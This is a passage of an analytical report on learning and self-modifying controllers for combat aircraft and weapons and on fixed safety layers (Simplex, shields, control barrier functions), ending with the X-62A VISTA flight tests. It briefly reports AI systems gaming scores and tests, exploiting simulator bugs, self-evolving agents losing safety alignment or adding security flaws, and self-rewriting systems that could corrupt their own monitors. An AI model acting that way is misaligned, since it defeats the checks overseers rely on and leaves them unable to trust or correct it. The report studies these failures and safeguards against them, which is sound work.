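Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000), in *Classifier systems in combat*, used a genetic algorithm to find manoeuvres for the X-31, an experimental American fighter that could stay under control after its wings had stalled. Their software was a learning classifier system, a set of if-then rules that match situations to actions. The genetic algorithm bred new rules, and the team tested them in simulated one-on-one combat. They wanted to discover new tactics, so they did not need rules that could safely fly an aircraft.

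The system found manoeuvres that beat a conventional fighter by exploiting what the X-31 can do after a stall. Test pilots judged the manoeuvres favourably but pointed out that the opponent always used the same strategy. A manoeuvre that beats one fixed opponent may rely on a habit that a real pilot would drop after the first encounter.

The team responded by letting both aircraft learn. Both developed interesting strategies, but the results became much harder to evaluate because of what biologists call the Red Queen effect. When each side's score depends on the other side, the scores no longer measure progress. If each aircraft wins half its fights in generation 10 and again in generation 100, both may have improved enormously or not at all. Operators of a weapon that kept evolving against an adapting enemy would have the same problem, because the weapon's behaviour could change while its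 success rate stayed steady.

One remedy is to measure a system against an opponent that does not change. The developers of ALPHA, a later system for controlling groups of unmanned combat aircraft in simulation, trained it against fixed earlier versions of itself. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes the project, which the company Psibernetix ran with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. ALPHA's main purpose at the time was to give human pilots a capable opponent to train against.

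ALPHA uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. An ordinary rule might treat an enemy aircraft as "near" below some exact distance and "far" above it, but in a fuzzy rule the aircraft can be partly both. Suppose one rule sets a defensiveness level of 80% for near threats, another sets 20% for far ones, and an aircraft counts as three-quarters near and one-quarter far. The blended level is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. The genetic algorithm tunes how distance translates into degrees of "near" and "far", as well as each rule's output.

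A fuzzy system needs a rule for every combination of conditions, so the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With three grades for each of 12 inputs, a single system would need 3¹², or 531,441, rules. If designers split the problem into four small systems with three inputs each, and a fifth that combines their four outputs, they need only 4 × 27 + 81 = 189 rules. ALPHA handled more than 150 inputs with a tree of such small systems. Ernest and Cohen acknowledge that the tree may miss some interactions between inputs in different branches.

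Training worked much like the toy example. The software created a population of ALPHA controllers, ran each in its own copy of the simulator, scored them and bred the next population. The score rewarded hits and penalised misses and losses, which would have been enough to produce a competent controller. The developers also deducted points whenever an aircraft was in danger, so that narrow escapes scored worse than safe wins. They say they designed the score "to completely capture the meaning of good behavior". The cases Lehman and colleagues collected make it hard to share that confidence in any score. But the team also let people fly against ALPHA and adjusted it afterwards, rather than relying on the score alone.

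In the reported fights, Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and experienced instructor, could easily beat the laboratory's previous controller, but he could not score a single kill against the mature version of ALPHA and lost every long engagement. ALPHA's side had shorter-range missiles and no support from a radar aircraft, but in the mission that the paper analyses it had four aircraft to the opponent's two. Lee had helped develop ALPHA's tactics and co-wrote the paper, which leaves formal results for later publications. Because ALPHA combined evolved rules with lessons from expert pilots, these fights don't show how much the genetic algorithm contributed.

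### Could anyone read and verify the rules?

This report counts rules as fixed only if people wrote their contents, so evolved rules don't qualify. ALPHA's developers chose terms such as "far away" and "very threatening", but the search determined much of how the rules used those terms. Once training stops, the result is a frozen model made of readable rules. A buyer told that a weapon is "rule-based" should therefore ask who or what wrote the rules.

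Readable rules are still an advantage. An inspector can read any one of ALPHA's rules and see roughly what it does, which isn't possible with the cells in Thompson's circuit or the connections in an image recogniser. It is harder to see what hundreds of rules will do together, especially when several partly apply at once and one system's output is another's input.

Ernest and Cohen propose leaving that work to a computer. They describe a way to translate ALPHA's fuzzy rules into formal logic, so that a program called a model checker can test a stated property against every possible starting condition. For example, an engineer might ask whether any combination of inputs would make ALPHA fire while a friendly aircraft is in the way. The checker either finds such a combination or establishes that none exists, which is a much stronger result than a clean record over 3,000 trials.

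Their paper presents this as a capability and does not give results for particular safety properties of ALPHA. The method also has two limits that better software would not remove. The proof assumes the rules' inputs are correct, so it offers no protection if a sensor or a learned recogniser labels a friendly aircraft as hostile. The checker also tests only the properties that somebody thought to write down. Ernest and Cohen distinguish verification, or checking whether engineers built the system right, from validation, or checking whether they built the right thing. The GenProg program that slept forever would have passed verification of its processor limit.

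A proof also applies only to the rules that were checked. ALPHA could already change its behaviour during a mission, for instance by changing the range at which it fired if opponents kept evading its missiles. The developers planned for it to learn more while in use. If they had included the adjustable values in the proof as a range, the guarantee could have covered every setting within it, but new rules would need a new proof. The developers say they can translate the rules at any time, so in principle a system could check each new version automatically before adopting it. This is a promising way to combine learning with fixed limits, but only for properties that engineers can state in terms of the system's inputs and outputs.

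### Agents that rewrite their own code

The latest systems of this kind evolve program code rather than digits or fuzzy rules. Each is a software agent built around a language model, and it edits the code that directs the model. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Because such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

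Their system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The process uses mutation and selection but not recombination, and the language model designs the mutations instead of making them at random.

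The team ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on one of the two benchmarks. The figures below are the percentages of programming tasks that the first agent and the best evolved agent solved.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after evolving on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, after evolving on Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
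| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new language model | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the new language model | 23.0 | 33.0 |

The third and fourth rows show that the agents also improved on a test that had played no part in the search, which is good evidence that they did not simply exploit quirks of one benchmark. In the last two rows, the same evolved code added about 40 points with one language model and 10 with another, so anyone who has to approve such a system can learn little from a test with one model about how the code will perform with the next.

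The best agent's lineage also included two changes, in rounds 4 and 56, that made the agent worse than its parent. A tester who rejected every version that scored below its predecessor would have eliminated that lineage. A version of the system that kept no archive and always built on its latest agent did less well overall. In a laboratory, an inferior intermediate version only takes up some computing time, but a fielded weapon would be using that version.

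All of these figures measure skill. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, but they warn that changes which improve a benchmark score could also introduce vulnerabilities, and that these could grow over generations if the benchmark doesn't measure safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested self-evolving agents for this kind of damage and found it was widespread, even in agents built on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some cases, safety alignment, the trained tendency to avoid harmful behaviour, weakened as an agent accumulated memories. In others, agents introduced security flaws when they made tools or reused existing ones. Freezing the model's parameters would prevent the forgetting that affects networks which keep training, but not this damage, because memories and tools are stored outside the parameters.

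Verification is also harder for the Darwin Gödel Machine than for ALPHA. A fuzzy rule set has a limited format, which makes it possible to check every input. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits Python, which can express any computable process, and Lehman and colleagues note that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. Engineers can still prove useful things about particular Python programs, but they cannot count on a proof for whatever code an agent writes next.

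Zhang and colleagues froze the language model, prevented the agents from changing how the system managed the archive or picked parents, and ran each agent in an isolated environment with a time limit. Some later work has loosened these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a paper from September 2026, describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its descendants as well as by its own score. Live-SWE-Agent operates outside the laboratory, rewriting its own tools while it works on a real task.

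### Evolving before approval and evolving in the field

Live-SWE-Agent is fundamentally different from ALPHA, whose developers evolved it almost entirely before anyone would rely on it. Developers who use evolution to design a learned component can run the process in a simulator, discard the failures, freeze the best version and test it for as long as they like. The evidence shows that this can work very well, but also that the winning version may have exploited the score, the simulator or the test. A flaw in a frozen version at least doesn't change, so testers can find it and developers can correct it in the next version.

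The search can continue after a weapon enters service without the weapon itself evolving. *Learning Sequential Decision Rules* describes a genetic algorithm that keeps improving rules in a simulator while a separate, active set controls the real system. From time to time, the user replaces the active rules with the best ones from the simulator. Each replacement is a gated update if people test and approve it.

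When a weapon evolves in the field, the new version takes over without that approval. A classic genetic algorithm is poorly suited to this because it learns by trying many bad designs. Thompson's search needed about 250,000 trials at five seconds each. No military could let a weapon make that many real attacks, most of them with inferior versions, to find a good one. A more plausible design would run the search in an onboard simulator and install the winner automatically, or use a language model to propose a few promising changes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Either way, the commander would be using a version that no person had tested, and any mismatch between the simulator and the battlefield would affect how the weapon behaved.

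A group of drones could also evolve without anyone choosing a fitness score. Lehman and colleagues distinguish breeding towards a goal from open-ended evolution, in which whatever survives and copies itself becomes more common. If surviving drones passed their software on to replacements, the versions that avoided destruction would spread, whether or not they identified targets well. This case is hypothetical, but the same kind of selection led Ofria's programs to copy themselves faster despite a rule against it.

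The evidence on evolution in the field comes from software. The video game NERO, released in 2005, let robot characters evolve while people played. During its development, the robots evolved a way to wiggle up vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine, which the developers had to fix. Shao and colleagues' findings are more worrying, because the agents they studied are the kind people use for real work. Neither case shows how a learning weapon would behave, but both give reason to expect changes its designers did not intend.

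None of the systems described here is a weapon in service. Smith and colleagues' manoeuvres came from simulations, and ALPHA was a simulation tool in 2016, although other learned controllers have since flown real fighter aircraft in tests. This research gives no example of a fielded weapon that evolves in use, an ability that China includes in its definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons. That does not rule one out, because a military that had such a weapon might well keep it secret.

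Zhang and colleagues suggest a safeguard that would apply to evolution both in the laboratory and in the field. An unmodifiable part of the system would evaluate the rest and be able to halt it. They mention this only briefly, as an idea worth exploring for software agents. Engineers who build aircraft and robots with learned controllers have been working on a version of it for years.

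## How can a fixed safety layer overrule a learned controller?

Engineers who put learned controllers into aircraft and robots often add a safety layer between the controller and the motors. They prove that this layer stops any command that would break the rules, instead of trying to prove that the learned controller is safe. Engineers call this run-time assurance because the layer checks commands while the machine is running. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) say it is emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems. Nearly all the applications they list concern movement, such as keeping a car in its lane or preventing an aircraft from hitting the ground.

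### The basic loop

In each cycle, the learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as a steering angle. A monitor then uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state that the command would lead to, including its position and speed. If that state is in the safe set, the states that the rules permit, the safety layer passes the command to the motors unchanged. Otherwise, the layer alters the command or replaces it with one from a backup controller, a simple program that engineers have usually verified in advance.

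The rules have to exclude both accidents and states in which an accident has become unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. A useful safe set contains only states from which the vehicle can go on obeying the rules. For a car that can brake at a rate *a*, the highest safe speed at a distance *d* from the wall is √(2*ad*).

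With the safe set defined this way, a vehicle that starts in the set stays in it. If the proposed command would keep the vehicle in the set, the layer passes it. Otherwise the backup takes over, and engineers have already shown that the backup keeps the vehicle in the set. The next state is safe in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to every state after it.

This argument doesn't depend on how the controller picks its commands, so the controller could be a neural network, a person or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the controller. This makes the design attractive for a system that keeps learning, because the proof would still hold even if the system's parameters θ changed every minute. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting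 the learned controller's authority, without making the controller fully verifiable.

Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller by itself. They also advise against adding a safety layer where a simple controller would be enough, because the layer adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify, and a slow one, bubble sort, that someone has proved correct. The engineer restricts the fast program so that it can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any. A small verified program then checks that the list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the items instead, so the output is always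 correct.

A fixed safety layer is worthwhile because it is much easier to check that a command will keep a drone inside a boundary than to work out the best command. Sorting involves a similar imbalance. Checking that a list of a million items is in order takes at most 999,999 comparisons, while sorting it with bubble sort can take about 500 billion. Target recognition offers no such shortcut, because a program that could reliably check the label "tank" would itself have to be a reliable tank recogniser.

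### Simplex: switching to a simple backup

Sha's Simplex architecture has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The two controllers should be of different kinds, because three copies of one network would all make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to design faults, which are common in learned components.

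Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions where the 747 laws can keep it stable.

The monitor should switch to the backup before the system leaves the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep it safe. A popular method instead simulates the untrusted controller a few seconds ahead and switches if the simulation ends in a violation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this method does not guarantee safety, because inertia and delays can leave the backup unable to prevent the violation. For example,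 a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, but a monitor that looks one second ahead detects a wall only from 20 m away. Miller and colleagues add that switching before the system leaves the recoverable set can be stricter than necessary, since it sometimes rules out perfectly safe uses of the untrusted controller.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance for simple machines, but this may be impractical for complex ones. In that case, the layer can simulate the backup manoeuvre from each predicted state and check that it ends in a known safe state, such as a ground vehicle stopped or an aeroplane circling. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulated manoeuvres are more sensitive to noise.

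Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use run-time checks so that the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. Hobbs and colleagues explain that, in this general approach, the backup only proposes escape routes and the layer checks each one. If a new route fails the check, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. The backup can then be a neural network too. Mehmood and colleagues prove their architecture safe, but Miller and colleagues class the guarantee as conditional because it holds only if the backup can recover from every state that counts as safe.

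The layer also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control once the system is safe and stable. If a monitor does so as soon as a danger passes, control can switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out motors and makes the motion jerky. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in charge until the system meets a separate condition, such as a fixed delay or a human operator's approval.

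Simplex can also restrict the learned controller too much, because it lets the controller operate only in the region engineers have certified for the backup. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use several backups and construct the safe region while the robot runs, to suit current conditions. This gives the learned controller a larger region to operate in while still requiring a certified way to return to safety.

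Sha says engineers must verify three properties: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the backup or the switch, the simple parts must run on time, and they must work correctly despite every fault the design allows for. Protection from corruption matters most in a system that rewrites itself, because a proof about the monitor cannot be relied on if the controller can edit the monitor's files. Sha and several collaborators planned to build the trusted part into a configurable chip, where faults in the operating system could not affect it.

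### Shields built from formal rules

A Simplex monitor typically checks whether a state lies in a certain region. A shield can enforce rules about the order and timing of events, such as "after losing radio contact, do not fire until contact returns". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to construct a shield automatically from a rough model of how the surroundings can behave and a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "next".

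The running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. A learning system opens and closes the inlet valve with the goal of saving energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The model of the surroundings gives only ranges for the flow rates. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out.

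A program treats this as a game in which the system sets the valve and the surroundings set the flows. It searches the game's 602 states for those from which the system can obey the rules whatever the flows are. The shield then permits only actions certain to lead to one of those states.

The resulting shield never lets the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second, with no outflow, would add 6 litres and fill the tank. When the water is low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose up to 3 litres before the valve can open again.

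Nobody had to choose the numbers 93 and 4, but unlike an evolved rule, they follow logically from limits that people wrote, so an inspector can check them by hand.

Engineers can place a shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after the learner, where it replaces forbidden ones. A shield placed after the learner also works with a controller trained without it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some behaviour consistent with the model could then lead to a violation. With a vaguer model, the shield therefore blocks more actions. If the inflow could reach 5 litres a second, the shield would have to keep the valve from opening above 84 litres.

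The guarantee holds only while the surroundings match the model. In the game, any run in which they depart from it counts as a win for the system, and the program merges these runs into a single "paradise state". If a faulty valve let in 5 litres a second when the maximum in the model was 2, the tank could overflow without contradicting the proof.

### Barrier functions: changing a command as little as possible

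A full switch to a backup can be abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the state *x* that is at least zero inside the safe set, exactly zero on its edge and negative outside it. The layer then allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

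Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The full theory also allows curves in place of the straight line α*h*. *h* can fall quickly far inside the safe set, where it is large, but must not fall at the edge, where it is zero. Ames and colleagues note that some earlier versions effectively required *h* never to fall, which would stop a vehicle in the middle of a field from moving closer to the fence.

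For example, a ground vehicle may have to stay inside a permitted area. If it is *h* metres from the edge and approaches it at speed *v*, then *h* falls by *v* each second, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*h*. The table uses α = 0.5 per second and a learned controller that keeps requesting 6 m/s. Its last column gives the highest speed from which a vehicle that can brake at 2 m/s² can stop before the edge.

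| Distance from the edge | Fastest permitted approach | Command after the layer | Fastest speed that allows a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 6 m/s | 8.9 m/s |
| 12 m | 6 m/s | 6 m/s | 6.9 m/s |
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |

At 20 m the layer leaves the requested speed unchanged, and at 4 m it cuts the speed to 2 m/s. In each case it picks the permitted command closest to the requested one, which engineers express as minimising the squared difference between the two. Once the vehicle is 12 m from the edge, it slows continuously, and its distance from the edge *t* seconds later is 12e^(−0.5*t*) metres. It is 4.4 m away after two seconds and 8 cm away after ten, and in theory it never reaches the edge.

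A larger α makes the layer step in later. With α = 2 per second, the vehicle could approach at 8 m/s from 4 m away. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the equivalent setting for controllers that act in separate steps. At one extreme of this setting, the layer checks only that the next state is still inside the set, and at the other it starts slowing the system early.

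The main theorem is that a system which starts in the safe set stays there. The example shows why. If *h* starts at *h*₀, it can never be less than *h*₀e^(−α*t*) after *t* seconds, and that quantity never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues state the mathematical conditions, and a real machine also needs good sensors and a fast computer for the mathematics to apply. Together the assumptions are:

- The system starts inside the safe set.
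- The equations for how it responds to commands are correct.
- In every state, the motors and brakes can carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition.
- *h* varies smoothly, and its slope is not zero on the edge of the set.
- The final commands do not jump when the state changes slightly.
- The layer has the true state and updates its commands quickly enough.

If small errors such as noise push the system out of the set, the same condition makes the controller steer it back towards it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system subject to disturbances stays within an enlarged version of the set. Suppose a slippery slope carries the vehicle outwards at up to 0.5 m/s. With α = 0.5 per second, the vehicle could end up at most 1 m beyond the edge, so engineers could draw the edge 1 m further in.

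The assumption about brakes is easier to violate. The worked example assumes the vehicle can change speed instantly, but a vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. If it were travelling at its full permitted speed 20 m from the boundary, it would leave the area even if it braked as hard as it could.

The remedy is to include braking distance in *h*. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) do this in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* for a spacecraft that must stay within 1,000 m of another. They set *h* = √(2*ad*) − *v*, where *d* is the distance left before the limit, *v* is the outward speed and *a* is the maximum acceleration. This is the formula for the car and the wall with the actual speed subtracted.

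Several reasonable rules can also combine to leave no permitted command. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that this can happen when safety rules conflict with the motors' limits. For certain linear systems, they provide a calculation that shows in advance whether a region is free of such conflicts. Without such a check, the layer might have no permitted command to issue when one is needed.

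### Hard limits and penalties

Developers can also teach a controller the rules during training by subtracting points for violations. In a more formal version, constrained reinforcement learning, the learner maximises its expected reward while keeping a measure of violations, such as the expected number per mission, below a ceiling. A common method multiplies this measure by a weight, λ, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises λ for as long as violations exceed the ceiling.

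Penalties make violations rarer but don't rule them out. Suppose a route along the boundary earns 5 extra points but carries a 3% chance of straying outside, which loses 100 points. The expected penalty is only 3 points, so a learner that maximises its score takes the route. A ceiling on violations also applies to an average, so a limit of 0.01 per mission allows ten in a thousand missions, any of which could be serious. Even a learner that met its ceiling in training could exceed it in unfamiliar conditions.

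Alshiekh and colleagues considered penalising the learner each time the shield corrected it. This can teach the learner that an action is unsafe without the system ever carrying it out. But they found no guarantee that the trained learner would stop choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Developers can combine the two, using penalties to reduce how often the shield intervenes and the shield to enforce the limit.

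Penalties can guarantee safety in special cases. Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the switch between an untrusted controller and its backup. They alter the rewards so that the best switching policy is certain to be safe if it earns a total of at least zero. The proof assumes the vehicle has a finite number of states, and it applies only to the best policy, which training may not find. The switch also becomes a learned component, so an inspector can no longer simply read the rule that triggers it.

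### Confining the learning and capping the mission

Some designs avoid much of this mathematics by letting only non-critical functions learn, so that no learned output can break a safety rule. Sha describes a comparable arrangement in aviation. The autopilot meets Level A, the strictest software standard, but the more complex guidance system that steers it can meet only Level C. Because the whole system must still meet Level A, the autopilot has to fly safely whatever directions it receives. Sha compares this to a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers and has to remain safe however often they press the button.

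Engineers could allow a weapon to learn in non-critical functions, such as fuel management or maintenance forecasting, while freezing the recogniser and writing the firing conditions as fixed rules. But it can be hard to decide which functions are non-critical. A learned route planner does not control firing, but it determines which objects the recogniser encounters and in what weather. If it learned to save fuel by flying through a foggy valley, the weapon might misidentify more objects even though its recogniser had not changed.

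Engineers can also set fixed limits on area, time and number of actions. The area limit is usually a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes a monitor that estimates every position a drone might reach, typically over the next 5 to 20 seconds. Because that calculation is too slow in flight, engineers would store the results in tables beforehand. If the drone might cross the geofence, the monitor alerts it or switches to a backup.

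A timer outside the learned software can enforce a time limit, and a limit on the number of attacks needs only a similar counter. When either limit is reached, the safety layer can block further attacks but leave the engine running, because a falling aircraft is also dangerous.

These limits cap the harm a weapon can do but don't prevent any particular mistake. A weapon limited to two attacks could attack the wrong object both times, but it could not attack a third time. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a more ambitious layer, an "ethical governor" that would check each attack against the laws of war.

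### Layers for controllers that keep learning

A safety layer also affects what a controller learns, because the controller receives the results of the corrected commands. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if the layer is perfect and blocks no more than it must, training with it in place does not reduce the performance the controller eventually reaches. Engineers could then design the layer first, train the controller with any standard method, and deploy the two together.

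*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) warns that frequent, abrupt corrections can destabilise a controller that is still learning. It proposes AutoSafe, which builds the monitoring and correction into the controller so that commands change smoothly. The paper accepts that hard overrides can give stronger formal guarantees. For a weapon, the override seems the better choice, because a weaker limit is worse than slower learning.

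A controller trained without a safety layer may also perform poorly once engineers add one. It could adapt by learning in the field, but in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the system simulates the retraining using a model of its surroundings and of the shield. The shield checks that a plan is safe for several steps ahead before the system acts. If the models are right and the system starts in the region that the shield covers, it never breaks the rules. The controller still changes without human approval, so this is in situ learning within fixed limits.

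In other recent work, the layer itself learns. This is useful when engineers don't know in advance which actions are dangerous, but the layer is then no longer a fixed rule. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield continuously from new data. The method involves a trade-off between safety and exploration, because a strict shield may block actions whose results would show that it was too strict.

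*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields that keep the probability of failure below a set limit. It proves that updating a shield at every step can allow unsafe behaviour. The paper's safe version blocks any unfamiliar choice the first time the controller proposes it, and can permit that choice only from the next episode (a complete run).

Suppose, for example, that the limit is a 1% chance of failure per mission, and each mission is equally likely to lead to a valley or a ridge. A shortcut in either place fails 2% of the time, so taking it in only one of the two places gives an acceptable overall risk of 1%. A shield that updates during the mission might approve the shortcut in whichever place the controller reaches. The controller then always takes a shortcut, and the risk is 2%. A shield that waits until the mission ends to update can consider both places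 together.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) adds an explicit test. The system proposes a larger safe set, which replaces the current one only if it passes a certification check on data that was not used to train the controller or grow the set. This avoids the weakness in Ofria's experiment, where programs evolved to pass the same test that selected them. The process resembles a gated update in which a computer approves the change. The acceptance test is now the fixed rule, and the limit on behaviour can move.

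Engineers can also restrict the learning instead of the commands. *SafeAdapt* (2026) first identifies a region of parameter values that it can certify as safe. If training would move θ outside that region, the method moves it back, so the controller can keep adapting, but only among versions that the proof already covers. In tests on two small grid worlds, this preserved the safety of the original task, while controllers trained with methods that only discouraged large changes no longer met the safety constraints. The proof covers only situations like those in the demonstration data, and grid worlds are far simpler than a battlefield. Even so, this is one of the few methods that could let testers know in advance what a learning system might become.

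A safety layer might also help a learning controller gain official approval. Baheri and colleagues point out that software which changes its behaviour in use conflicts in many ways with civil aviation's certification guidelines. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined how the US military's airworthiness criteria apply to neural controllers behind a barrier-function layer, including controllers that keep learning in flight. In the sections they analysed, they found two criteria that such controllers could not easily meet through the usual tests.

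They instead propose a written argument in which engineers would show that every command passes through the layer, that the layer outputs only safe commands, and that the barrier functions correctly express the safety rules. The evidence would include models of the vehicle and of disturbances such as wind, measurements of delays, tests of extreme cases and an authority's approval of each rule. For the criterion about hazards, the argument covers only hazards that the layer's constraints rule out. A geofence layer could support the claim that an aircraft stays in its area, but engineers would need separate evidence about everything the aircraft does there.

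## How well have fixed safety layers worked in tests?

The most prominent test of a fixed safety layer around learned controllers used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies with experimental control software. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots as part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Much of the data from those flights is not public, so smaller experiments with drones and simulated aircraft are a better source of measurements.

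### Learned pilots inside limits from the 1990s

The controllers learned to dogfight by reinforcement learning in simulators. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they practised in "billions" of simulations and consistently beat human pilots there. The simulations at first had no rules against overloading the airframe, so a controller could have won with a manoeuvre that would break a real aircraft. The team added such rules before the live flights.

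The aircraft also had protection that did not depend on the agents' training. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, describes a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. This is the Simplex idea of switching to a trusted backup. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 so that they could run learned controllers, but left the trips unchanged.

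Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot and told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots". But he says every test flight counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. A safety trip can still be disconcerting, because the situation seems to keep getting worse for a moment. The limits therefore have to be tighter than the airframe's, to leave room for the recovery.

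The first agents made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. On these flights, agents from DARPA's programme fought computer-generated opponents at close range, and agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory's programme fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range.

The agents later flew against real opponents, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to attacking ones, including nose-to-nose passes. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), an official account, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This was presumably their closing speed, at which they would cover that distance in a little over a second.

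### What 21 flights can establish

Kohler also reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software "across 21 test flights". Sources disagree about which flights these were. Kohler gives 21 as the total in a passage about the whole period from installing the agents to the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine, reporting on a call with the programme's leaders, says the agents flew 21 missions before the dogfights began. Kohler's official total is the better reading, so the 21 flights probably include the dogfights, but neither source lists the flights individually to confirm this.

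Twenty-one flights is a small sample. Even if they had been independent trials of a single design, a record without accidents would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of flights end in an accident. But the team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight, so the version of the agent that flew in the last dogfight had little test history of its own.

The trips did stay the same, and they have a much longer record. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* credits the aircraft with 30 years of demonstrated onboard safety protections. That history is a stronger reason to trust the arrangement than the 21 flights are. The arrangement also let the engineers work quickly. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the laboratory's team could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without safety or airworthiness problems.

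According to public accounts, engineers made those changes on the ground and loaded the revised agents from laptops beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off. The accounts do not describe any agent that rewrote itself in flight. The updates were therefore closer to gated updates than to in situ learning. In theory, the trips would work just as well for an agent that learned in the air, but the flights did not test this.

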